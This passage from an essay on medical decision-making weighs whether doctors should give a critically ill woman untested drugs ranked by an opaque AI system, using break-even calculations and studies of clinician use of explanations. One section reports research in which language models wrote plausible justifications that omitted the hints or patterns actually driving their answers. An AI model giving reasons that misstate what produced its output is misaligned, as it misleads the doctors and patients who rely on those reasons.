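Suppose ten of the 4,000 drugs that the system scored for the woman would help her. With the same error rates, the system would mark nine of those ten as promising, along with about 200 of the other 3,990. Only about 4% of the drugs it marked as promising would help her. The highest-scoring drug may well have a better chance than the others in that group, but the test result does not show how much better.

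These problems are worse for drug C. No human has taken it, so the system can evaluate it only from its chemistry and laboratory results. The pairs that the system was trained on mostly involved drugs with a long history in patients.

### What a useful track record would look like

The woman's doctors would learn far more from the system's past suggestions of untested drugs for patients whom the recognised treatments had failed. Someone would need to have recorded each suggestion before the outcome was known, and then followed every patient who took the drug, including those who died within days.

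The record would also have to show whether the system's confidence matched how often its recommendations worked. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. As the Castleman case showed, a score of 0.84 from a drug-ranking system is not the probability that the drug will work. The system's makers could turn such scores into calibrated probabilities only by finding out how often drugs with each score had worked.

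A handful of patients would not be enough to show whether the system's recommendations work. Suppose that ten patients, each with a 20% chance of survival, take the drug that the system ranked first for them, and four survive. That is twice as many as expected, but even if none of the drugs affected survival, four or more patients would survive about 12% of the time. If 20 out of 50 survived, the survival rate would be the same, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good only about once in a thousand times.

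Even then, the doctors' forecasts would have to be right. If the patients' true chance of survival without the drugs had been 35%, 20 survivors out of 50 would be unremarkable. A comparison group would solve this problem, and so would a trial that randomly assigned patients to the system's first choice or a specialist's.

A record like this would combine different drugs and diseases, so it would be evidence about the system rather than about drug A in particular. Doctors similarly take a colleague's hunches more seriously if earlier ones have proved right. With such a record, London's argument would apply to the woman's case, but nobody appears to keep one.

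The record would still give only an average. If it showed that one suggestion in ten saved a patient who would otherwise have died, her doctors could start from an estimate that drug A had a 10% chance of saving her, but they could not tell whether she was a better or worse candidate than the other patients in the record.

### What an explanation could add

An explanation might let them adjust that estimate, most obviously by revealing a mistake in the data. If the ranking depended heavily on one blood result, her doctors could repeat the test. If the second result was normal, they would have a reason to ignore the recommendation, even if the system had a good record.

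Some mistakes lie in what the system has learned. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients.

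London draws a different lesson from this case. He thinks the prediction was sound and the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is fair, but somebody has to notice the mismatch between the prediction and the decision. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it, because the model's predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care.

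A drug recommendation could go wrong in the same way. Suppose drug A is a tablet, and the system has learned from hospital records that patients who took it tended to survive. They may have survived because they were well enough to swallow tablets. A doctor would spot the problem at once if shown that pattern, but could not detect it from the ranking alone.

An explanation could also show that the woman differs from the patients whose data led the system to recommend drug A. If those patients had milder disease and working kidneys, the recommendation might not apply to her.

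An explanation might also suggest a laboratory test. If the system chose drug A because it blocks a certain protein, the patient's doctors could test whether she has too much of that protein before giving her the drug.

Finally, an explanation would help doctors deal with side effects, though less so for drug A, whose common dangers they already know. But many drugs act on the body in more than one way, and without an explanation her doctors would not know which of drug A's effects was supposed to help. Chan points out that a doctor treating a side effect sometimes needs to know roughly how the main treatment works to avoid undoing it.

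*Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) describes a more general benefit of seeing a system's reasons, which is that doctors can challenge them. In its example, a doctor prefers one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into that reason and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the system had been opaque, she would have had to either overrule it, even though it is right more often than she is, or abandon her own judgement without finding out what was wrong with it.

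They also cite a real example in which an AI model linked creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, to the outcomes of certain cardiac arrest patients whom doctors had put on an artificial heart and lung machine. Researchers then developed a new score, which included creatinine, for deciding who should get that treatment.

Some explanations don't help the doctor or the patient. Lim and colleagues discuss another team's example of a system that recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, with the patient's fondness for badminton as an important factor. That might stand in for something medically relevant, or it might be a quirk of the data, and the doctor and patient can't tell which from the explanation.

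### Do explanations help doctors in practice?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that doctors should not expect much from the explanation tools of the time. They gave the example of a heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a system's answer. The colour shows which areas mattered, but not which feature of those areas did. It might have been a patch of infection, the outline of the heart or a texture that no human would notice. A doctor is likely to assume it was the feature she would have looked for herself. They recommended testing the systems thoroughly instead of relying on such explanations.

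Sarah Jabbour and colleagues then tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI system. According to The Hospitalist, they showed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and asked for a diagnosis. Some of the AI predictions shown with the cases came from an ordinary model, and others came from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Of the 457 participants, 226 also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

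Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), notes that the explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased model. The difference between −11.3 and −9.1 could easily be due to chance, though a modest benefit remains possible and a better tool might do more. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said there was "still a lot to be done" on explanations that clinicians can understand.

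Intensive care doctors have taken part in experiments closer to the woman's situation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 of them in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a safe or unsafe AI recommendation beside four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could revise the doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctor looked.

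The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 eye fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors fixated on each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

The doctors seemed to resist the unsafe vasopressor advice. On average, their final doses differed from the unsafe advice by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but from the safe advice by only 0.04. There was no such gap for fluids. Most likely, they recognized the unsafe vasopressor doses because they already knew what a reasonable dose looks like.

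The doctors also rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they had looked at it. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), also found that doctors' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its influence on their prescriptions. A hospital therefore cannot learn whether explanations work by asking its doctors if they like them.

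AI advice affects what doctors do. Another simulation study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), found that doctors changed a dose after seeing the advice in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Before seeing it, they had disagreed widely with one another despite having identical information.

The most encouraging result comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), which first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. The system's recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians the system's imperfect advice on six complex decisions.

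Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the system, they would have been correct 31.8% of the time. Less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to the physician, led to worse decisions, with 42.9% correct. So doctors can use a simple recommendation from a flawed system without always following it.

This does not carry over easily to drug A. These physicians know sepsis well and have strong views about fluids and vasopressors before they see a computer's recommendation. The woman's doctors have no such views about drug A for her disease. They are less likely to notice if its ranking is a mistake, and they might also believe a misleading explanation more readily. None of the experiments asked doctors to judge a new use for a drug, so nobody knows how much worse they would do.

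In *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, Wabro warns that doctors using explainable AI (XAI) in an emergency may not have time to examine an explanation closely enough to find its errors. He argues that a well-designed opaque system may then be preferable to a poorly designed one that explains itself. The woman's doctors probably have a few hours, and perhaps a few days, which is enough to repeat a blood test or phone a specialist.

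Together, the experiments suggest that the woman loses less from the system's opacity than Chan fears. A heat map or a list of important features would probably not have saved her from a bad recommendation. A definite claim about her disease that someone could check would help her much more.

### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, can now write a fluent case for drug A in seconds, naming proteins and pathways and citing references. The model may have proposed the drug itself, or the hospital may have asked it to explain another system's choice.

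Her doctors might want to know whether the stated reason produced the recommendation, and often it didn't. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the new questions. They wrote plausible arguments for their answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

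Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

The problem is greater when a language model explains another system's ranking, because it may have no access to whatever produced that ranking. Lim and colleagues compare such a model to a skilled rhetorician hired by a doctor to defend all her decisions. His speeches would be convincing whether or not the decisions were good, so a sensible patient would ignore them. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) likewise write in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a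 prediction is dependable.

A reason can be good even if it had nothing to do with the decision. Lim and colleagues imagine someone who, purely out of dislike, reports a colleague for stealing office supplies. The theft is still a good reason to report him. Similarly, the patient's doctors can check whether a stated reason for giving drug A is good without knowing whether it influenced the system's recommendation.

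Suppose the language model's explanation is that drug A blocks a certain protein, that patients with her disease have too much of it, and that a particular study found this. Her doctors can check whether the study exists and reported this finding, look for later studies with conflicting results, and measure the protein in her blood. If these checks support the explanation, the doctors have a medical argument for drug A as good as one from a specialist.

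The doctors should be careful about how much a language model's case for drug A proves. The model could probably write a respectable case for hundreds of the 4,000 drugs, since most drugs affect something connected with inflammation. To test this, the doctors could ask the model to argue for drug A and for ten other drugs picked at random from the list. A specialist who did not know which drug had ranked first could then read all 11 cases. If the case for drug A did not stand out, it would add very little to the ranking.

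The doctors should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the ranking and the written argument both draw on the same three papers, the agreement between them is not independent support.

Because the doctors do not know whether the stated reason produced the ranking, they cannot conclude that the ranking was a mistake if the reason turns out to be false. The system may have chosen drug A on other grounds. Even a sound reason is no evidence that the system will be right about the next patient, as Lim and colleagues point out. Only a record of its past suggestions could provide such evidence.

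## Weighing an untested drug against not giving it

The woman's doctors have no such record, but they still have to choose whether to give her the drug. Without it, she has a one-in-five chance of survival, so they need to know how likely the drug must be to work for giving it to improve her chances. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out a general method for such choices in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, and a version of it fits her case. The figures below about her and the system are invented.

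### The break-even probability

The calculation needs four numbers:

- *s₀*, her chance of survival without the drug, which is 0.2
- *s₁*, her chance of survival if the drug works, after allowing for its side effects, which is 0.6
- *h*, the share of patients who would otherwise have survived but whom the drug kills when it does not work, which is 0.1
- *p*, the chance that the drug works for her, which nobody knows

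If the drug works, her chance of survival is 60%. If it doesn't, she keeps only nine-tenths of her original chance, or 18%. Her expected survival with the drug is therefore

p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀(1 − h)

This is higher than s₀, her survival without the drug, when

p > s₀·h / (s₁ − s₀(1 − h))

With her figures, the right-hand side is 0.02 divided by 0.42, so the break-even probability is about 4.8%. If the drug were more dangerous, with h at 0.3, the break-even probability would be about 13%.

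These thresholds are low because she could gain much more than she could lose. A drug that works adds 40 percentage points to her chance of survival, and one that doesn't work takes away two points (or six, if h is 0.3). The rule is simpler in odds (the chance that the drug works divided by the chance that it doesn't). The odds must be better than s₀·h / (s₁ − s₀), which is 1 to 20 for the safer drug and 3 to 20 for the more dangerous one.

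The result depends heavily on how accurately the doctors have judged her prognosis. If her true chance of survival without the drug were 35%, the break-even probability for the safer drug would rise from 4.8% to about 12%. The result also depends on how much a working drug would help. A drug that raised her chance of survival only from 20% to 30% would need a 17% chance of working to break even.

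### Estimating the chance that drug A works

Suppose again that ten of the 4,000 drugs would help her, but the system marks only eight of them as promising, along with 5% of those that wouldn't help. Eight of the roughly 208 drugs marked promising would work, or 3.9%. If drug A is typical of that group, its chance of working is just below the 4.8% required.

A small amount of further evidence could change the answer. Suppose a blood test is five times as likely to be positive in patients drug A would help as in patients it wouldn't. A positive result multiplies the odds that the drug works by five, which raises the chance to about 17%. An explanation of the ranking might be weaker evidence. If a convincing explanation is twice as likely to be found for a drug that works as for one that doesn't, finding one doubles the odds and raises the chance to about 7%.

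| What supports the drug | Chance that it works | Expected survival if h = 0.1 | Expected survival if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 3.9% | 19.6% | 15.8% |
| Ranking and a convincing explanation | 7% | 21.1% | 17.4% |
| Ranking and a positive blood test | 17% | 25.0% | 21.7% |

Her chance of surviving without the drug is 20%. The explanation justifies giving the safer drug but not the more dangerous one, whereas the blood test justifies giving either.

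An explanation is valuable in this calculation because, like a blood test, it can raise or lower p. Suppose the doctors would find a convincing explanation for 80% of the drugs that work and 40% of those that don't. They would then give the safer drug in the roughly 42% of cases where they found one and withhold it in the rest, where its chance of working would have fallen to about 1.3%. Across 1,000 patients like her, this would save about five more lives than withholding the drug from everyone. A blood test that was positive for 70% of the drugs that work and 14% of those that don't would save about eight more.

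The system's opacity leads to deaths only where an explanation could have changed the doctors' decision. If the drug were almost harmless, like a short course of vitamin B6, they would give it whatever the explanation was. If h were 0.3, they would withhold it even after a convincing explanation.

A fluent paragraph from a language model should raise the odds by much less than a doubling. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from the start of human trials to approval if human genetics linked their target to the disease. That effect is similar in size to a doubling, but it comes from a specific kind of evidence that researchers had checked.

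### Why the highest score is usually too high

A drug ranked first out of 4,000 may deserve more credit than a typical promising one, but its score probably exaggerates how good it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value from many, it tends to turn out to be worse than estimated, even if no individual estimate is biased. This happens because an option is more likely to come first if the error in its estimate was in its favour.

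In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so people who pick that option will be disappointed by that much on average. The gap grows with the number of options. If all 4,000 drugs were equally useless and their scores had the same kind of errors, the top score would average about 3.6.

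The remedy is to move every estimate towards the average before comparing them, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism". The larger the errors are compared with the real differences between drugs, the further each estimate should move. If the two are about equal, the doctors should halve each estimate's distance from the average. If the errors are twice as large, they should cut it to a fifth.

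This correction can change which drug ranks first. Suppose drug A scores 3 points above the average and drug C scores 4, but the errors for drug C are twice as large because nobody has ever taken it. After the correction, drug A is 1.5 points above the average and drug C is only 0.8 above. Without the correction, the system would tend to favour drugs it had little information about.

The curse is weaker when one option really is much better than the others. In a correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated some results and again found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. A large gap between the top two scores is therefore somewhat reassuring, if the scores are reasonably accurate. The gap was small in the Canadian surgeon's case, where adalimumab beat rituximab by only 0.0035.

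A first-place drug can still be more likely to work than the average promising drug. If the system ranks drugs well, the ones that work should be more common near the top of the list. Suppose two of the eight useful drugs are in the top 20. A drug in the top 20 would then have a 10% chance of working, which is enough to justify giving the safer drug without any explanation.

The type of mistakes the system makes determines whether useful drugs collect at the top of its list. Random errors rarely give a useless drug an extremely high score, but a systematic error easily can. If the system has learned that patients who swallow tablets tend to survive, it may rank a useless tablet first, and the very top of the list could be worse than the rest. Doctors cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of error the system is making.

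### How often promising drugs fail

The invented figure of ten useful drugs in 4,000 matters a great deal, and no study can establish the true number for a rare disease. Success rates in drug development offer a rough way to check whether the figure is too optimistic.

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, 47% of drugs succeeded in Phase 1, 28% in Phase 2 and 55% in Phase 3, and 92% of those submitted for approval eventually reached the market. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval. A drug like B, which has completed Phase 1, would have about a 14% chance, which is higher than the estimate from the FDA's rougher figures.

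The rates also vary by field. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the chance of approval from Phase 1 at 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Estimates also depend on the data used. Conter and Ion (2025) estimate that 20.8% of drugs entering Phase 1 win approval, three times Norstella's figure. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warn that earlier estimates relied on fairly small and possibly unrepresentative samples from industry databases.

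Drug B's chance of helping the woman is probably lower than 14%. Companies choose a disease for a new drug after years of laboratory and animal work on that disease. Drug B's makers may have developed it for a different illness, and the system's recommendation is the only reason to think it might treat hers.

Phase 2 results are only weak evidence that a drug does better because an AI system suggested it. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the best-known count, by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1 but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. If such drugs had the ordinary Phase 2 success rate of 28%, four or more out of ten would still succeed about 30% of the time.

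Later figures are inconclusive. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75% success rate in Phase 1 for AI-enabled drugs at small companies, well above that of comparable drugs. In Phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase 3 to judge. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a better Phase 2 result, with 45% of drugs from AI-based companies advancing compared with 29% across the industry, but this too is based on limited data.

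*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers a likely reason for the pattern. AI seems good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, which is most of what Phase 1 requires. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and the woman's doctors are unsure whether it does.

Individual results have been mixed. The most encouraging example is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 mL of lung capacity while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, and a Phase 3 trial has begun. However, the earlier trial had only 71 patients (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*).

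Many AI-discovered drugs have also failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. BenevolentAI, which suggested baricitinib, cut 30% of its staff after its own lead drug failed, according to the 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery*. As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, though people disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered.

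Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, conclude that AI-derived drugs face the same obstacle in Phase 2 as other drugs. Their conclusion is reasonable, but most of the evidence concerns systems that design molecules or find drug targets. Roland notes that only a small share of the drugs in the IQVIA count came from using AI to choose which disease a molecule should treat, which is close to what the woman's system does. Her system's success rate could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

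In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) agrees that strong evidence that a target drives a disease improves a drug's odds, but adds that a pattern nobody can explain may also predict patients' outcomes if its connection with them is reliable enough. An unexplained ranking could therefore raise p by more than any explanation would, but the doctors cannot know whether this one does without a record of the system's past suggestions.

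### Does a dying patient have anything to lose?

The woman has a 20% chance of surviving without the drug, and she could lose that chance by taking it. People often argue that a dying patient has nothing to lose by taking an untested drug, but as far as survival goes, this is true only of a patient who is certain to die without it. For that patient, s₀ is zero, so the break-even probability is also zero and any chance that the drug works is worth taking.

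Her poor prognosis limits how much she can lose. Even if the drug killed every patient it failed to help, it would improve her expected survival as long as its chance of working was above 33%. The remaining step is to estimate h, and three well-known trials show how badly doctors can misjudge it.

The first is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested the heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Doctors had already been prescribing the drugs widely and had not noticed the extra deaths, because some heart patients die suddenly anyway.

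In the formula, h was about 5%. These people had a 96.5% chance of surviving without treatment, so even a drug that prevented every death would have needed a better than even chance of working to justify that risk. For the woman, the same value of h gives a break-even probability of only 2.4%. A risk that should rule out a drug for fairly healthy patients may therefore be acceptable for her, although her failing organs would probably make h higher for her.

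TGN1412 was an antibody that activates immune cells. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received it in its first human trial, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Ganesh Suntharalingam and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a severe inflammatory reaction began within 90 minutes, and that all six volunteers then had multiple organ failure. They survived with intensive care. The woman is already in intensive care with an inflammatory disease, so the same reaction would probably kill her.

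Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, caused harm much more slowly. Researchers had tested it in mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks, and doses hundreds of times higher than the human dose had caused no toxic reaction, according to *TGN1412*, a history of the TGN1412 trial that also covers fialuridine. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that four earlier human trials had not identified any toxicity either. In 1993, 7 of the 15 patients in a longer trial developed liver failure after 9 to 13 weeks of treatment. Five died and two survived with liver transplants, as *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* recounts.

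*2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 patients in earlier trials had taken fialuridine for two to four weeks without apparent liver damage, but within six months three had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. It reports seven deaths in the final trial, while other accounts report five. Stopping the drug did not reliably stop the harm, and some patients fell ill after the researchers had halted treatment.

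Fialuridine is a reason for particular caution about drug B, because it had also passed a similar short safety trial. If h were 7 in 15, which counts the two patients who needed transplants, the woman's break-even probability would be about 19%.

These trials are famous because they were exceptional, so they show how high h can go rather than its usual value. Elizabeth Horstmann and colleagues examined 460 Phase 1 cancer trials with almost 12,000 participants and reported in 2005 that 0.49% died from the toxic effects of treatment. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 10.6%. Most participants had advanced cancer, but they had to be well enough to join a trial, which the woman might not be.

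Patients may do better when doctors match a drug to something they have measured. *Challenges and perspective of drug repurposing strategies in early phase clinical trials* gives a response rate of 4–11% in older Phase 1 cancer trials that accepted patients regardless of their tumours' biology, and 19–77% in trials of newer drugs matched to that biology. The newer drugs were often better, so matching can't explain the whole difference, and a response doesn't necessarily mean that a patient lives longer.

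Very ill patients sometimes die from experimental drugs. The company Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug it had designed with computer modelling, after two treatment-related deaths in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

An untested drug can harm a patient who would have died anyway, in ways that survival figures don't measure. It might take away the last week in which she would have been awake enough to talk to her sister. It might cause pain or confusion, or keep her on machines while everyone waits to see whether it works. It could also make her ineligible for a trial of a more promising treatment, since many trials exclude people who have recently taken another experimental drug.

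### Drugs A, B and C

The three drugs differ in how dangerous they might be and in how much evidence the system had about them. The values in the next table are invented but plausible. Drug C starts with a lower chance of working because the system had no human data on it. The last column shows how strong any further evidence would have to be.

| Drug | h | Break-even probability | Chance of working, on the ranking alone | Evidence needed to reach break-even |
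|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4.8% | 3.9% | Multiplies the odds by about 1.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 13% | 3.9% | Multiplies the odds by about 3.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 1% | Multiplies the odds by about 25 |

Giving drug A requires very little supporting evidence. A plausible link to her disease that a specialist has checked would be enough, even if it had nothing to do with the ranking. If h were below about 8%, the ranking alone would be enough. Her doctors can estimate h fairly well, because they know drug A's side effects and can look up how patients with failing organs have coped with the drug. They may also be able to reduce h, for example by watching closely for infection and stopping the drug early.

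For drug B, a convincing explanation would not be enough by itself, but the positive blood test would be. The doctors would also have to allow for dangers that a short trial in healthy volunteers could not reveal. A drug that leaves the body within hours would be safer to try than one that persists for weeks, since they could stop it if she got worse. (Regulators apply their own tests of risk and benefit before they allow access to such a drug.)

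No explanation of a ranking could plausibly multiply drug C's odds by 25. That would take strong results in animals with a similar disease or some experience in humans, though a drug with human experience would no longer fit the description of drug C. The figure of 0.5 for h is also little more than a guess. TGN1412's developers were badly wrong despite having animal data and a careful argument for their starting dose.

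So the lack of testing is a strong reason to withhold drug C and a substantial one to withhold drug B. The recommendation's opacity matters mainly when a drug is close to its break-even point, as drug A is. In that case, the sensible response to a missing explanation is to look for other evidence, because even weak evidence might be enough to decide whether to give the drug.

### What survival figures leave out

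The formula treats every survival as equally good and every death as equally bad. The woman might survive with permanent brain damage or on dialysis, and she might find only one of these outcomes acceptable. A drug that kept her alive for three months would count as a success if the doctors measured survival at 60 days and a failure if they measured it at a year.

The doctors can include some of this by adding a cost, *c*, for the burden of treatment. It represents how much chance of survival she would give up to avoid that burden. The condition then becomes

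p > (s₀·h + c) / (s₁ − s₀(1 − h))

If she would give up one percentage point to avoid the side effects and the extra days on machines, the break-even probability for drug A rises from 4.8% to about 7%. If she would give up five points, it rises to about 17%. A different patient who wants every possible chance might give up nothing. Because c depends on personal preference, the doctors have to learn it from this patient or, if she is too sedated to answer, from her sister.

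Some considerations do not fit into the formula. Ibrahim and Hudson claim that clinicians owe patients an account of their decisions. This claim is not about survival, so we cannot settle it by estimating p.

### When the doctors do not trust their own estimate

All of this assumes that the doctors can put a number on p. Suppose they think it could be 1% or 13% but have no idea which. If both values are equally likely, the doctors can use the average, 7%, for a single decision about survival, because expected survival rises in a straight line as p rises. That average is above drug A's break-even probability, so the uncertainty by itself is no reason to withhold the drug.

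The case for caution is that errors in p and h are unlikely to cancel out. The optimizer's curse and published stories of remarkable recoveries make p look too high, while estimates of h tend to be too low because they leave out undiscovered dangers. Also, if a hospital follows the same system for 200 patients, a flaw in it may harm many of them before anyone notices, whereas one specialist's bad idea usually affects only a few.

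These are good reasons to lower the estimate of p and raise the estimate of h. The doctors should then compare the new figures and act on the result. If they also demand an extra margin of safety because the drug is untested, they are counting the same doubt twice.

Patients also die because doctors are cautious. If drug A really had a 17% chance of working and h were 0.1, withholding it from 100 patients like her would lead to about five more deaths. Those deaths would be very hard to see because people would blame the disease, whereas if a patient dies after taking an unusual drug, her family and the hospital will ask whether the drug killed her. Doctors therefore have more to fear from giving a bad drug than from withholding a good one, even when withholding it causes more deaths.

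In a 2019 paper, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat found a similar imbalance in drug approval by weighing the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting useful ones. Trials normally accept a 2.5% risk of declaring that a useless drug works. The researchers calculated that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would be above 20%, but that the usual standard was too lenient for some milder diseases.

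Their argument supports accepting weaker evidence when patients are likely to die soon, which favours drug A. It supports using drug C much less strongly, because they were asking how to interpret the results of a completed trial, and nobody has given drug C to a patient.

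## Whether refusing the treatment wrongs the patient

The survival figures show which choice gives the woman better odds, but they do not determine what her doctors owe her. Whether they wrong her by refusing the treatment depends on the reasons they have at the time. For example, doctors can harm a patient without wronging her if they withhold a drug on good evidence that it is dangerous and it would in fact have saved her. If they refuse a drug for a bad reason, they can wrong her even though the drug would have failed anyway.

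Two short arguments give opposite answers. Both look stronger in general terms than they do when applied to drugs A, B and C.

### The argument for refusing

1. A doctor may give only treatments whose justification she can assess.
2. She cannot assess an opaque recommendation.
3. So she must refuse the drug.

Holm (2023) gives the first premise serious support in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. He points out that clinicians choose which evidence to present to a patient, so they must be able to defend its quality and relevance. In his example, an opaque system advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. Her doctor can describe the side effects but cannot say why this operation should work better than the alternatives. Telling her that the system is usually right would not give them much to discuss. Holm accepts that a good validation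 record might sometimes be enough alone, but thinks more is needed when doctor and patient decide together.

The premise is harder to defend if it means that nothing can outweigh the lack of an explanation. In *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, Prince and Savulescu count explainability among the reasons that bear on using an opaque system, but they do not give it "lexical priority", which would mean satisfying it before considering anything else. That seems right for a patient with an 80% chance of dying, because a missing explanation can count against drug A without ruling it out.

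Another problem with the argument is that its first premise concerns the justification for a treatment, while its second concerns a recommendation. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone or something reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. The woman's doctors cannot explain the ranking, but they may still be able to justify drug A from its safety record, a blood test and a specialist's view of how it might act on her disease. The conclusion follows only if they have no reason to use drug A besides the ranking.

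If the doctors have no other evidence, drug A falls just short of its break-even probability, and refusing it is reasonable because the evidence is too weak. They know less about drug B, which has been tested only in one short trial in healthy people. Drug C has almost no evidence to assess, so the first premise rules it out. But the premise would still rule it out if a famous immunologist had proposed it and written ten pages of reasons. The argument is right about drug C because nobody has tested the drug, and the system's opacity adds very little to the case for refusing it.

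### The argument for giving

1. The patient will probably die.
2. The drug offers some chance.
3. Nothing else does.
4. The patient wants it.
5. So refusing it is wrong.

The first premise is true whichever drug the system ranked highest. The third is false as stated, because the intensive care the woman already receives gives her a 20% chance. But no recognised treatment would improve that chance.

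The second premise leaves out the danger of the drug. Almost any drug on the list offers "some chance" in the sense that it might work, but the patient needs a better chance of surviving than she has without the drug. On the invented figures, the ranking alone would not justify giving any of the three drugs. Drug C would cut her chance of survival by nearly half, to about 10.5%, and the doctors would protect her from that loss by refusing it.

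Her wishes, the subject of the fourth premise, rule out some reasons for refusing. If she wants drug A, her doctors can't refuse it on the grounds that the side effects would be too unpleasant, since that is for her to judge. But wanting a drug does not make it more likely to help, and doctors do not owe patients every treatment they ask for. A surgeon may decline an operation that would probably kill the patient, however much he wants it.

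A better version of the argument would be that doctors should give a drug if it improves the patient's prospects by her own standards, she wants it, no better option is available, and giving it wrongs nobody else. This version is plausible but covers fewer cases. Drug A would qualify with a little supporting evidence, and drug B with good evidence. The doctors are unlikely to find enough evidence for drug C to qualify.

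Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless a stronger consideration overrides it) to align their own verdicts with those of the systems. They add that such systems will often be opaque. The woman's doctors have no such obligation yet, because nobody knows whether this system is better than a specialist at choosing untested drugs.

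### Chan's exception for patients in dire straits

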